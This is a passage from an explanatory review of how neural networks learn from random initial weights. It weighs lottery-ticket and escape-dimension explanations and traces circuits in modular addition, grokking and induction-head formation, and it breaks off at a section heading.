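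To test the prediction, Martinelli and colleagues used another four-neuron teacher and trained 4,000 students at each width from four to seven. Wider students failed less often, but the failure rate fell far more slowly than either way of counting predicts.

The main problem is the assumption that the subnetworks are independent. Each neuron in the eight-neuron network belongs to 35 of the 70 subnetworks, with the same initial weights in all of them, so one badly initialized neuron affects half the subnetworks. Even two subnetworks that share no neurons influence each other, because gradient descent adjusts both according to the error of the whole network's output. If one subnetwork pushes the output too high, gradient descent adjusts the other to lower it, whatever the other would have learned alone.

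Martinelli and colleagues also considered two more modest ways of counting. The first treats only subnetworks with no shared neurons as separate chances, so that a network of width eight has two. The second treats each neuron as a separate chance and says that the network succeeds if at least four of its neurons do. Here are the failure rates that each method would predict if the four-neuron network failed 90% of the time:

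| Width | All four-neuron subnetworks independent | Single neurons independent | Only non-overlapping subnetworks independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 88% |
| 6 | 21% | 53% | 85% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 37% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.06% | 24% | 81% |

The measured failure rates fell between the predictions of the two modest methods. At least on this task, this rules out the idea that the benefit of width grows with the number of subnetworks, but not the weaker idea that a wider network is more likely to include enough well-placed neurons.

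The embedding experiment gives some support to the weaker idea. In that task, 93 of 100 random four-neuron students failed, so the method that treats all subnetworks as independent predicts that a random five-neuron student would succeed about 30% of the time. Although that method exaggerates the benefit of width, students with a winning start did better than it predicts, succeeding 65% of the time. The initial weights appear to have made success more likely without guaranteeing it.

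### Escape dimensions

If wide networks don't succeed by holding more tickets, something else must explain their success. Martinelli and colleagues propose an explanation based on the error landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the error is its height. At a local minimum, every small step leads uphill, so gradient descent stops there even if much better solutions exist elsewhere. A saddle is also flat at its centre, but at least one direction leads down. Martinelli and colleagues argue that adding neurons turns local minima into saddles, and they call the new downhill directions *escape dimensions*.

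The argument builds on theorems that Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000. The construction starts with a narrow network stuck at a local minimum and splits one of its neurons into two copies with identical input weights. If the original neuron had output weight $a$, the copies get output weights $\gamma a$ and $(1-\gamma)a$. These add up to $a$, so the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero.

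But the two copies can now move apart. Suppose that $\gamma = 1/2$, and let $\phi(w)$ be the neuron's response when one of its input weights is $w$. Raise that weight by $\delta$ in one copy and lower it by $\delta$ in the other. Their joint contribution becomes

$$\frac{a}{2}\big[\phi(w+\delta) + \phi(w-\delta)\big] \approx a\,\phi(w) + \frac{a}{2}\,\delta^2 \phi''(w).$$

The first-order effects cancel, leaving a change in the output that the single neuron generally could not have produced. If this change reduces the error, the old minimum is now a saddle and training can continue. If it increases the error, giving the copies output weights of opposite sign ($\gamma$ below 0 or above 1) reverses the effect. Whether training can escape the old minimum can therefore depend on how the neuron is split.

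Martinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a student with three hidden neurons and a teacher with four, all using a smooth version of ReLU. The student gets stuck at a mean squared error of about $10^{-4}$. They then return to the same initial weights, split the third neuron in two, and train again. The two copies start with the same input weights and almost identical output weights. At first the wider student follows nearly the same path as the narrow one, and its progress slows at about the same error. Near the old minimum, the tiny difference between the copies grows until they separate, and all four neurons reach the teacher's weights.

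In this example, training builds a neuron's role instead of selecting it. The fourth neuron began as a copy of the third, so it had no lucky weights of its own, and their roles diverged only when they reached the saddle. However, three neurons could not have matched this teacher, so the example doesn't separate the benefit of an escape route from the benefit of having enough neurons. A second example avoids this by starting with a four-neuron student, which has enough neurons but still gets stuck. Splitting one neuron lets the student escape to a lower error, but it then stops at another local minimum.

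Escape routes therefore help most if good solutions are also common. Martinelli and colleagues use formulas from earlier work to count families of zero-error solutions and families of saddles inherited from narrower networks. For a four-neuron teacher, the formulas give:

| Neurons in the student | Families of zero-error solutions | Families of inherited saddles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 51 |
| 5 | 360 | 181 |
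| 6 | 3,720 | 603 |

They acknowledge that these counts don't give the probability of reaching a good solution, which also depends on the size of the region of the landscape from which training reaches each solution.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) test this in more detail in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. They simulated 10,000 random starts at each of three student widths, with a 17-neuron teacher and all output weights fixed at one. Students with 17 neurons often got stuck, and their final errors clustered at a few distinct levels. Each level corresponds to a number of student neurons that point away from the teacher's neurons while the others compensate for them, which removes the gradient that would have turned the misaligned neurons around. Local minima remained with one extra neuron, but with two, most final errors were close to zero. This supports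 the escape explanation, although they also found that extra neurons remove the simplest local minima first and that some more complicated ones can persist.

The number of available directions also seems to matter in ordinary image networks. In *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) confined training to a random slice of weight space. Each direction in the slice changes all the weights together, so the slice doesn't correspond to any subnetwork. The chance of reaching a given error jumped from near zero to near one once the slice had enough dimensions. They kept the size of the network fixed, so this isn't a direct test of adding neurons, but it does show that training can succeed in a small part of the space without anyone selecting a special subnetwork.

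### Width as a search for lucky neurons

The best case for the lottery view comes from sparse parity, a task on which neurons can be lucky in a precise sense. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies this task and explains it with a light bulb and $n$ switches. Only $k$ of the switches matter, and flipping any one of those toggles the light. The network sees random switch settings and the state of the light, and has to learn which switches matter. XOR is the case with two switches that both matter.

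This task is hard because any group of fewer than $k$ switches reveals nothing about the light, so there are no partial clues to follow. Edelman and colleagues prove that gradient descent needs enough resources in total, roughly

$$\frac{\text{width} \times \text{training steps} \times \text{examples}}{\text{chance of success}} \gtrsim \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 100 switches, four of which matter, the right-hand side is about 3.9 million. More of one resource can make up for less of another, so a wide network may succeed with less data than a narrow one needs.

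To show how, Edelman and colleagues start each neuron with connections to $s$ randomly chosen switches. A neuron is lucky if these include all the switches that matter. The probability of this is about $(s/n)^k$. If $s$ is 20 in the example above, about one neuron in 800 is lucky. That neuron has to pick out four switches from 20 instead of 100. The number of examples this takes grows as $s^{k-1}$ instead of $n^{k-1}$, so a lucky neuron needs about 125 times fewer examples. A network with several thousand neurons will probably have a few lucky ones, which can learn the task from a dataset too small for the others. Edelman and colleagues prove that gradient descent then learns the parity when $k$ is even and the network is wide enough.

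They also did about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and up to a million examples. At every dataset size, widening the network either increased the success rate or left it about the same, sometimes raising it from 0% to 100%. The pattern also appeared with ordinary initial weights, which connect every neuron to every switch.

In a smaller experiment, they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to compute the parity of five switches out of 50. Each neuron started with connections to just two switches. They kept the five neurons that ended up with the largest weights, reset them to their initial values and retrained them alone several times, with the data in a different order each time. The five neurons did badly at first but soon learned the task, while most groups of five with fresh random weights did not. This suggests that the chosen neurons couldn't compute the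 parity at the start, but their initial weights made it easier to learn. Training in the lazy regime, where a network stays close to its linear approximation, couldn't have learned the parity from so few examples, because it needs on the order of $n^k$ examples for a parity of $k$ switches out of $n$.

*Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, a version of XOR in which the inputs form four clusters hidden among many irrelevant dimensions. A perfect solution needs at least one neuron for each cluster. In a simplified version of the task, training cannot recover if several neurons start out heading towards the same cluster and leave another uncovered. If each neuron picked a cluster at random, four neurons would cover all four clusters only 9% of the time, and ten would do so 78% of the time. Extra neurons therefore help for the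 reason the lottery picture gives, by adding chances of a good start, although each chance here is a single neuron rather than a subnetwork.

Martinelli and colleagues reply that this kind of work has changed the meaning of "ticket" from Frankle and Carbin's subnetworks to individual neurons. These theories apply mostly to shallow networks or other special conditions in which neurons can learn without much interference. Martinelli and colleagues make the same point about Pinson (2026), whose *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* describes neurons competing to learn each feature. They say defenders of the lottery picture need to define a ticket and state the conditions under which the picture works, but they don't claim that it is always wrong.

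This seems a fair objection to the popular explanation, but it doesn't undermine Edelman and colleagues' results. The two explanations are also compatible, since some neurons may start in good positions while others acquire a role by escaping from a saddle. On sparse parity, the lottery explanation also predicts which neurons will learn the task, which the escape-dimension explanation doesn't.

### What remains of selection

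The remaining claim is that training can select *neurons* whose initial weights put them near a useful role. *Luck Matters* (2019) had already described a version of this in teacher-student networks. Student neurons that happen to overlap most with a teacher neuron move towards it quickly, while the outgoing weights of irrelevant neurons shrink to zero. A neuron's initial weights therefore favour a particular role, but the neurons still have to change and end up working together.

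In a follow-up, *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of luck explains. They calculated how closely each student's initial neurons matched the teacher's under the best possible pairing, then tested whether the match predicted the outcome of training. It predicted success better than chance, and it helped predict one kind of failure, in which a neuron drifts so far that its ReLU is always on or always off for the training data. But it was no better than chance at predicting failures in which no neuron drifted that far and the student still got stuck. Those failures seem to depend on how the neurons interact during training.

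Bebchuk and Shavit found a similar dependence on context in their toy logical task. Some features that started near a suitable final code kept it through training, but others did not, mostly at neurons where many features were competing for space. They therefore describe a winning ticket as a family of compatible locations for features rather than one particular subnetwork.

Which starts are lucky also depends on the training method. Sandbrink and colleagues got more students to succeed by speeding up learning in the output weights and slowing it in the hidden neurons' biases. This gave neurons with the wrong output sign time to correct it before they drifted out of range. Under standard training, when one student neuron had to match one teacher neuron, no student that started with the wrong sign succeeded.

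All these studies of lucky neurons used small tasks, and nearly all the networks had one hidden layer. Edelman and colleagues also tried deeper networks on 16 real datasets, including credit records and physics measurements, and found that greater width usually improved accuracy when data was scarce. They suggest that the same search occurs in these networks, but they didn't trace which neurons succeeded. In a deep network, a neuron's inputs come from earlier layers that also change during training, so weights that suit those inputs at initialization may not suit them later.

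## Small networks in which the outcome can be traced to the initial weights

Most studies of lucky neurons predict whether training will succeed. For a few small networks, researchers have predicted which role a particular neuron will take. They can do this because they know what the finished circuit looks like and can measure how close the random weights are to it before training.

### How waves add numbers

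The best-understood case is modular addition, the remainder task that random transformers also learned. If the divisor $p$ is 23, for example, 7 + 20 gives 4. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number. For a pair $x$ and $y$, it adds their two weights, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by each of its 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest total across all neurons.

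After training, each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave, and so do its output weights:

$$\theta[j] = \alpha\cos(\omega_k j+\phi),\qquad \xi[j]=\beta\cos(\omega_k j+\psi),\qquad \omega_k = \frac{2\pi k}{23}.$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of full cycles a wave makes over the 23 numbers. Both of a neuron's waves have the same frequency, which can be any whole number from 1 to 11. The magnitudes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the heights of the waves, and the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ shift them sideways. In the trained neurons, $\psi$ is twice $\phi$.

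Waves suit this task because arithmetic with remainders goes round in a circle, like the hours on a clock. The mathematics is simplest if each neuron squares its input instead of applying the ReLU. This is a fair substitute, because when He and colleagues swapped in squaring after training, the network still got every answer right. (With cubing, it fell to chance.) A neuron that squares $\cos(\omega_k x+\phi)+\cos(\omega_k y+\phi)$ produces, among other terms, $\cos(\omega_k(x+y)+2\phi)$, which depends on the sum of the two numbers. The doubled phase in that term is the reason the output wave needs a phase of $2\phi$. Multiplying by the output wave gives the neuron's contribution to the score of answer $j$, which is proportional to

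$$\cos^2\!\Big(\tfrac{\omega_k(x-y)}{2}\Big)\big[\cos(\omega_k(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(\omega_k j+2\phi)+\cos(\omega_k(x+y+j)+4\phi)\big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets helps. It peaks when $j$ equals $x+y$ or differs from it by 23. The other two terms depend on $\phi$ and cancel when many neurons have the same frequency and evenly spread phases, as they do in the trained network.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. For 7 + 20 and $k=1$, the useful term is 1.00 for the correct answer, 4, and 0.96 for 3 and 5. If we add up all 11 frequencies and leave out the terms that cancel, 4 scores 5.25 and almost every other answer scores −0.5. The exceptions are 14 and 17, the remainders of 7 + 7 and 20 + 20, which score about 2.4 because of the squared cosine in front of the brackets. In a test with 128 neurons of fixed size, He and colleagues found a prediction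 error of 1.64 when all the neurons shared one frequency and nearly zero when they covered all 11.

### Competition among frequencies

Any list of 23 numbers can be written exactly as the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one at each frequency. Every neuron therefore starts as a mixture of all 11 frequencies, and training leaves it with one. The initial mixture doesn't mean that the random network held 11 faint addition circuits, because any 23 numbers, such as house prices, can be decomposed the same way. But the initial weights might determine which wave survives in each neuron.

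He and colleagues analysed this for very small initial weights and neurons that square their inputs. With such small weights, the network gives all 23 answers almost equal probability, so the gradient for each neuron depends almost entirely on that neuron's own weights. Within a neuron, each frequency also grows or shrinks independently of the others. Its growth depends on its magnitudes and on its phase misalignment $D = 2\phi-\psi$, which is zero when the phases have the relation found in trained neurons:

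$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D.$$

Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start with equal magnitudes, one with $D = 0.2$ and the other with $D = 1.5$. The cosines of $D$ are 0.98 and 0.07, so the first frequency initially grows fourteen times as fast. A frequency with $D$ between about 1.57 and 4.71, where the cosine is negative, shrinks at first.

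The second frequency grows slowly only at first, because training also moves $D$ towards zero. But growth speeds up with size, so an early lead keeps widening. Solving the equations for these two frequencies, with $\alpha=\beta$ at the start, shows that the second has grown about threefold by the time the first has grown tenfold, and only about fourfold by the time the first has grown a hundredfold.

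Initial magnitude matters too. Doubling both magnitudes makes them grow four times as fast, or twice as fast relative to their size. In the same example, the frequency with $D=1.5$ would win if it started about a fifth larger than its rival. Initial magnitudes usually differ by more than that when weights are random, so magnitude may matter as much as phase in practice.

He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the smallest phase misalignment in a neuron very probably comes to dominate. The proof assumes very small initial weights, squared activations, training on every pair, and equal starting magnitudes for all the frequencies in a neuron. Because the magnitudes start equal, it covers only the effect of phase. Their evidence about magnitude comes from experiments, in which frequencies that started larger and better aligned were larger after the same amount of training.

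Squaring is also a poor choice for training the network, because a few well-aligned neurons grow so fast that they dominate the output. For ReLU neurons, He and colleagues analysed only the simpler case in which each neuron starts with a single frequency. Such a neuron mostly keeps its frequency, and its phases align as before, but weaker waves appear at multiples of that frequency. They have no proof for a ReLU neuron that starts with a mixture of frequencies.

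Martinelli and colleagues object that parts of a network do not train independently. This objection doesn't apply to the early stage of training that He and colleagues analyse, because the weights are too small for the neurons to affect one another much. It does apply once the weights have grown enough for the neurons to change the network's predictions.

### Changing the initial weights to change the winner

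*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already studied this competition in a deeper network, where it takes place across the whole input layer instead of within each neuron. The network gives each of the two numbers a trainable embedding of 128 values and passes the embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. After training, the embeddings arrange the numbers in a few circles, each with its own frequency. With $p=59$, only about three to five of the 29 possible frequencies survive.

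Ding and colleagues tested whether the initial embedding determines which frequencies survive. For each of ten initial embeddings, they redrew the other initial weights and the training data 50 times. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85, but the strongest frequencies didn't always survive.

They also split a random embedding into its frequencies, strengthened or weakened one, reassembled the embedding and trained the network. The altered frequency survived nearly every time when they had made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they had made it much weaker. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the initial weights favour one outcome, because changing part of the random draw changed the circuit as expected.

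In another intervention, Ding and colleagues initialized embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost nothing at the others. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes strengthened one of the nearly absent frequencies instead of keeping the second. A frequency therefore did not always need to be strong at initialization to end up in the trained network.

Ding and colleagues also used a frequency's strength and early growth rate to predict whether it would survive, and were right 83.8% of the time. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so always predicting death would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The 83.8% accuracy therefore means little unless they balanced the surviving and dying frequencies.

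The surviving frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network couldn't do the task. Keeping two still left a high error, while keeping three brought it close to zero. A frequency's own initial strength therefore can't fully explain which set of frequencies survives.

They argue that good circles already exist at initialization when the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, since a weighted sum of the random values can then place the numbers in a perfect circle. This is true, but a weighted sum can also produce any other arrangement of the numbers, including a useless one. Supermasks raise the same problem, because a random network contains every solution equally. The weighted sum also has to be fitted to all 59 numbers, which leaves none to test it on, so the circle doesn't count as active at the start.

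### Grokking

The main experiment by He and colleagues used every pair of numbers for training, so it couldn't show when the circuit begins to work on new pairs. When researchers hold some pairs back, modular addition often shows *grokking*: the network gets all its training examples right early on, but starts getting new ones right only much later, sometimes quite suddenly, which makes it look as if the circuit formed without any precursor. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022.

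Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the first detailed account of the circuit in 2023, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took apart a small transformer trained on modular addition and found that it turns the numbers into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, then combines them using identities such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

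They also found that this circuit grows smoothly during training, even though accuracy on new examples does not. In Bebchuk and Shavit's summary, the circuit strengthens gradually, and then a rapid cleanup suppresses its competitors.

He and colleagues followed the same process in their own network, using 75% of the pairs for training. They added strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. By about step 2,200, the network had memorised the training pairs. It got about 70% of the test pairs right, but only because it treats $x+y$ and $y+x$ identically and had often trained on the same pair in the other order. It failed completely on pairs it had not trained on in either order.

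Yet the waves were already emerging at that point. Each neuron had begun to favour one frequency, with much noise at the others. Until about step 10,000, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay reduced the noise, and the test error fell sharply. Slow cleanup by weight decay then brought accuracy close to 100%. The jump in test accuracy therefore came well after the frequencies had begun to compete.

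Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a 48-neuron network on modular addition with $p=67$ and extracted lottery tickets from it at various points in training, always resetting their weights to their initial values. Tickets from before about epoch 25,000, when the original network had not yet fully generalized, never fully generalized either. With later tickets, accuracy on new pairs rose almost as soon as accuracy on the training pairs did, so most of the grokking delay disappeared.

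Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the overall size of the ticket's weights, or the number removed, could alone explain the speedup. A full network with its initial weights scaled down to the same overall size as the ticket's generalised much more slowly than the ticket. So did networks with the same number of weights removed before training, whether at random or by standard methods, and these networks did worse than the full one. The speedup therefore depended on which weights were kept.

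As with other tickets, that choice came from a network that had already learned the task. The ticket's weights looked random at first but were periodic by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random. The mask also changed fastest just as the original network began to generalise. This counts against the idea that one subnetwork stands out from the start and simply grows.

Minegishi and colleagues also used edge-popup to search for a mask in a network that had memorised its training pairs. The mask raised accuracy on new pairs to 92%, so pruning the memorising network could produce a circuit that generalises. But the weights being pruned were no longer random. If memorisation left a noisy version of the wave solution in this network, as it did in He and colleagues' network, pruning may have worked mainly by removing the noise.

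### Neurons that turn and then grow

Modular addition is unusual because researchers know the useful features in advance. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* studies a more general process in networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and sort inputs into two classes. Pinson treats each neuron's input weights as an arrow. The arrow's direction determines what the neuron responds to, and its length helps determine how much the neuron affects the output.

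At any moment in training, each neuron has a target direction. Early in training, this is roughly the sum of the inputs from the class the neuron initially responds to more strongly, minus the sum of the inputs from the other class, counting only inputs that make the neuron fire. The target therefore depends on both the training data and the neuron's random initial weights.

A neuron that starts far from its target mostly turns towards it and hardly grows. Once it is close enough, it begins to grow quickly, which Pinson calls unlocking. If $a$ is the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights, and $\delta$ is the remaining angle to the target, then

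$$a(t) \propto e^{\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert\cos(\delta)\,t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $\lVert\gamma\rVert$ measures the strength of the training signal. Take two neurons with the same target and the same starting size, whose values of $\cos\delta$ are 0.95 and 0.75. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about 38-fold.

The first neurons to grow reduce the network's error, which weakens the gradient for every other neuron with the same target. The slower neurons then have little error left to correct and stay small. Pruning by weight size removes them, which would explain why the neurons in winning tickets had favourable initial weights.

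Pinson tested the theory with 250 neurons and small greyscale images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. In a network trained on 200 images from very small initial weights, the angle at initialization predicted "to a large degree" which neurons ended up largest. Pinson shows this in plots but reports no correlation value. The angle at step 500, shortly before the error began to fall, was a clearly better predictor, so the first few hundred steps determined part of the outcome that the initial weights had not.

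With initial weights of a more usual size, neurons aligned less and the exponential pattern was less clear, though the early angle was still useful for predicting final size. With 2,000 images, the pattern weakened further. This fits the difference between rich and lazy training, because larger initial weights leave the neurons' directions closer to where they started.

Pinson's equations also assume that the same inputs make each neuron fire throughout the period they describe, which is not generally true. A ReLU neuron fires only if its total is positive, so turning it can change which inputs make it fire, and that changes its target. In the tiny XOR network, a single training step stopped each neuron from firing on one of the four inputs.

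Pinson acknowledges that gates generally change during training, but suggests that neurons with similar directions start with similar gates and targets, so they turn towards one another until they fire on the same inputs. Their gates can then stay the same until the error falls. This is plausible for a short period early in training, but Pinson offers it as a conjecture and does not prove it.

Two further problems prevent a complete prediction. First, neurons compete within groups, and some groups progress more slowly than others, so a neuron that is still small at step 500 may belong to a group that has hardly started. Second, when the error begins to fall, gates and targets can shift in favour of neurons that started badly, and some of these may catch up.

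*Feature Purification* describes features as winning "lottery tickets" at initialization, but predicts that most neurons' trained weights have only a small correlation with their initial weights, for example below 0.2. Its experiments with larger image networks support this prediction. A slight initial advantage may therefore determine which neuron learns a feature, even though training produces nearly all of the feature's final form.

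### Tickets for Boolean formulas

Some of the clearest evidence about what a mask does to an untrained network comes from Bebchuk and Shavit's logical task. The network has to decide whether a formula made of several four-variable clauses is true. The formula is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true. A neuron can detect a clause by giving positive weights to all four of its variables. Neurons that push the output away from "yes" have one positive weight and three negative ones. These two patterns are the codes that Bebchuk and Shavit look for in the network.

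In one representative run, they trained the full network and made a mask that kept the largest 25% of the weights in its main layer. They then measured accuracy at each stage of the lottery ticket procedure:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained, with all its weights | 97.8% |
| Trained, with the mask applied | 72.5% |
| Initial weights, with the mask applied and no retraining | 85.6% |
| Initial weights, with the mask applied and then retrained | 96.3% |

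The mask worked better on the random weights than on the trained weights it came from. The trained network's codes depended on the full set of weights, and removing three quarters of the weights destroyed many codes, whereas removing the same weights from the untrained network created codes.

This can happen because each entry in a code is a sum of many weights. Suppose an entry should be positive, but its random weights are 0.5, −0.9 and 0.3, which sum to −0.1. Deleting the −0.9 raises the entry to 0.8. The masked network therefore contains codes that were not active before, which is why Bebchuk and Shavit warn against describing a ticket as "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights".

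Retraining the masked network added more codes and moved some of them. In the example run, one neuron was on course to carry the codes for four clauses, but training moved one of those codes to another neuron. When a neuron carries many codes, the signals from different clauses interfere with one another. The output sums contributions from all the neurons, so each clause needs a detector, but any neuron can hold it. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore count a code as recovered if it reappears anywhere in the network.

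They also compared larger sets of runs, since a single run could be a fluke, using masks that kept half the weights. Retraining with a mask taken from a trained network reached 76.7% accuracy on average, close to the full network's 77.1%, while retraining with a random mask reached 73.6%. Before retraining, the two kinds of mask left about the same share of places in the network close to a code, 37.1% and 37.0%, but the locations differed. Of the places that later held a finished code, 69% were already close to it under the trained network's mask, compared with 55% under a random one.

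The full network is a better test of how much the random initial weights matter, because it has no mask chosen after training. Of the places where it ended up with a finished code, 59% had been within one wrong sign of that code at initialization, compared with 39% of all places. The initial weights therefore favoured some places over others even without pruning. But the other 41% of the finished codes formed in places that had started more than one wrong sign away.

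### What the random draw decides

In all three cases, the random initial weights influence which neuron or frequency wins, while the task largely determines what kind of solution it becomes part of. He and colleagues found the same arrangement of waves in every training run. With a different seed for the initial weights, frequency 3 would end up in other neurons, but some neurons would still have it, and the phases would still line up in the same way. Likewise, the logical clauses determine what a code looks like, and the random weights affect which neurons carry it.

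The initial weights can therefore favour a particular role for a neuron even when they don't favour the circuit as a whole. If nearly every set of random weights leads to the same kind of circuit, that circuit is due to the task and the training process. Ding and colleagues' network is an intermediate case, because it keeps only a few of the available frequencies and the initial embedding influences which ones. Ding and colleagues also note that other studies have found networks that learn different algorithms for the same task, so the task doesn't always determine even the kind of solution.

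Small initial differences affect the outcome because training amplifies them, but these results don't show that the circuits were active at the start. A random neuron with a mixture of 11 frequencies doesn't add numbers, and a neuron pointing roughly towards its target doesn't yet recognise aeroplanes.

These networks also differ greatly from large language models. They have one or two hidden layers and usually a few hundred neurons or fewer, and the predictions are clearest when the initial weights are unusually small. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their position to having cured cancer in mice. Researchers can measure the phase misalignment or the distance to a code only if they already know the form of the finished circuit, and they know this for few of the circuits in a language model.

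## How induction heads form in language models

Researchers understand finished induction heads well enough to trace their development from random weights to a working circuit. Given the sequence "a b c a b", a model with an induction head predicts "c", because "c" followed the earlier "b". This prediction doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so the circuit also works on random tokens.

The circuit needs two kinds of attention head, in different layers. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trace them through the same example:

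1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity across. The position of "c" now also carries the information "preceded by b".
2. An *induction head* in a later layer compares the current token, the final "b", with this information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "c", attends to that position and copies "c" to the output.

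The induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head supplies the information that "c" came after "b", and nothing uses that information until the induction head exists. Gradient descent strengthens a part only if doing so lowers the error, so it is hard to see how it could build either head first. This might suggest that training finds a circuit already present at initialization.

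However, the circuit isn't active before training. Fittschen and colleagues test for it by having a model read 128 random tokens and then the same 128 again. A head's score is its average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. Chance is about 0.008. An untrained model scores about 0.006, while one of the induction heads in their trained English model scores 0.70.

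### Sudden appearance and gradual growth

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021. The following year, Olsson and colleagues reported that these heads form abruptly, early in training. As they form, prediction error drops suddenly and the model improves at in-context learning, the ability to use new information in its prompt without any change to its weights.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, reproduced the jump in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads each. Each example showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the network had to predict. The labels were random in each example, so the network had to find the answer in the context. It first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen,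 which gave 50% accuracy, and then made no visible progress for a while. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

A toy model shows how steady growth can look like this. Singh and colleagues consider several quantities that have to multiply together to give the right result. Reduced to three single numbers with a target of 1, the error and its slope with respect to $a$ are

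$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-abc)\,bc .$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope for $a$ is 0.01 in size. If $b$ and $c$ were already at 1, it would be 0.9, or 90 times as steep. Under continuous gradient descent, the product $abc$ takes 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, then only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. A plot of the error alone would show a plateau and then a sudden drop, even though all three numbers had been growing the whole time.

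Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out which parts of the real circuit multiply in this way. Throughout training, they replaced some of the network's internal activity with what a finished circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left for training | How the error fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
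| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much as before |
| All of the first layer's part | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The first layer's part and matching | Copying | Smoothly from the start |
| The first layer's part and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes mainly from three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching step in the induction head, and the step that copies the answer to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy. But when they increased the number of possible labels, the model learned copying much more slowly, which delayed the formation of the whole circuit. Increasing the number of character classes slowed matching instead.

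We should expect the jump if training builds several parts at once and each part's gradient depends on how developed the others are. The jump is therefore not evidence that training has found a finished circuit.

### Learning the circuit from zero

In the toy model, growth never starts if all three numbers are exactly zero, because then every slope is zero. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simplified transformer learns the induction circuit even when every weight starts at zero. So, at least in that transformer, an induction head doesn't need a faint version of itself in the random weights.

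Their network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output layer. It sees $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then has to give the label of one of the items. Muşat and colleagues prove that if the weights start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace however large the network is. So 19 numbers describe the whole network at every moment of training. In their experiments, only three of these became large:

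- $\alpha$, how strongly each label attends to the item before it
- $\beta$, how strongly the final item attends to the label that carries a matching item
- $\gamma$, how strongly the output copies what the second layer retrieved

These three make up an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner.

An induction head can form from zero weights because an attention head with zero weights still attends equally to every position it can see and returns their average. That average includes the correct label, so it is slightly better than no answer, and $\gamma$ has a gradient from the start.

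Once the output copies from the second layer, attending to the right label lowers the error, so $\beta$ can grow if something distinguishes that label from the others. The first layer's averages do this weakly. For example, the second item is the third token in the sequence. The first label comes before it and can't attend to it. The item's own label is the fourth token and gives it a weight of 1/4 in its average, while the third label is the sixth token and gives it only 1/6. An item therefore has more weight in its own label's average than in any other label's, and $\beta$ can grow by using this difference. Sharpening the first layer's attention then lowers the error immediately, so $\alpha$ grows next.

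Muşat and colleagues prove that the three numbers always emerge in this order in a version where only they can change. $\gamma$ emerges in time proportional to $N$, and the whole circuit forms in time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the whole circuit take roughly four times as long to form.

This largely resolves the puzzle about the two halves. Each half is of some use while the other is untrained, because untrained attention is already a blurred version of both. One could call this a precursor present before training, but it comes from how attention works, not from the random initial weights.

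The proof depends on simplifications. It treats the query and key matrices as a single matrix. If they were separate and both started at zero, neither would receive a gradient. It also assumes only one head per layer. An ordinary transformer has several, and like identical neurons, they need random weights to become different. On this account, the random weights help determine which heads form the circuit, but the circuit's design doesn't depend on them.

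### What sets the timing

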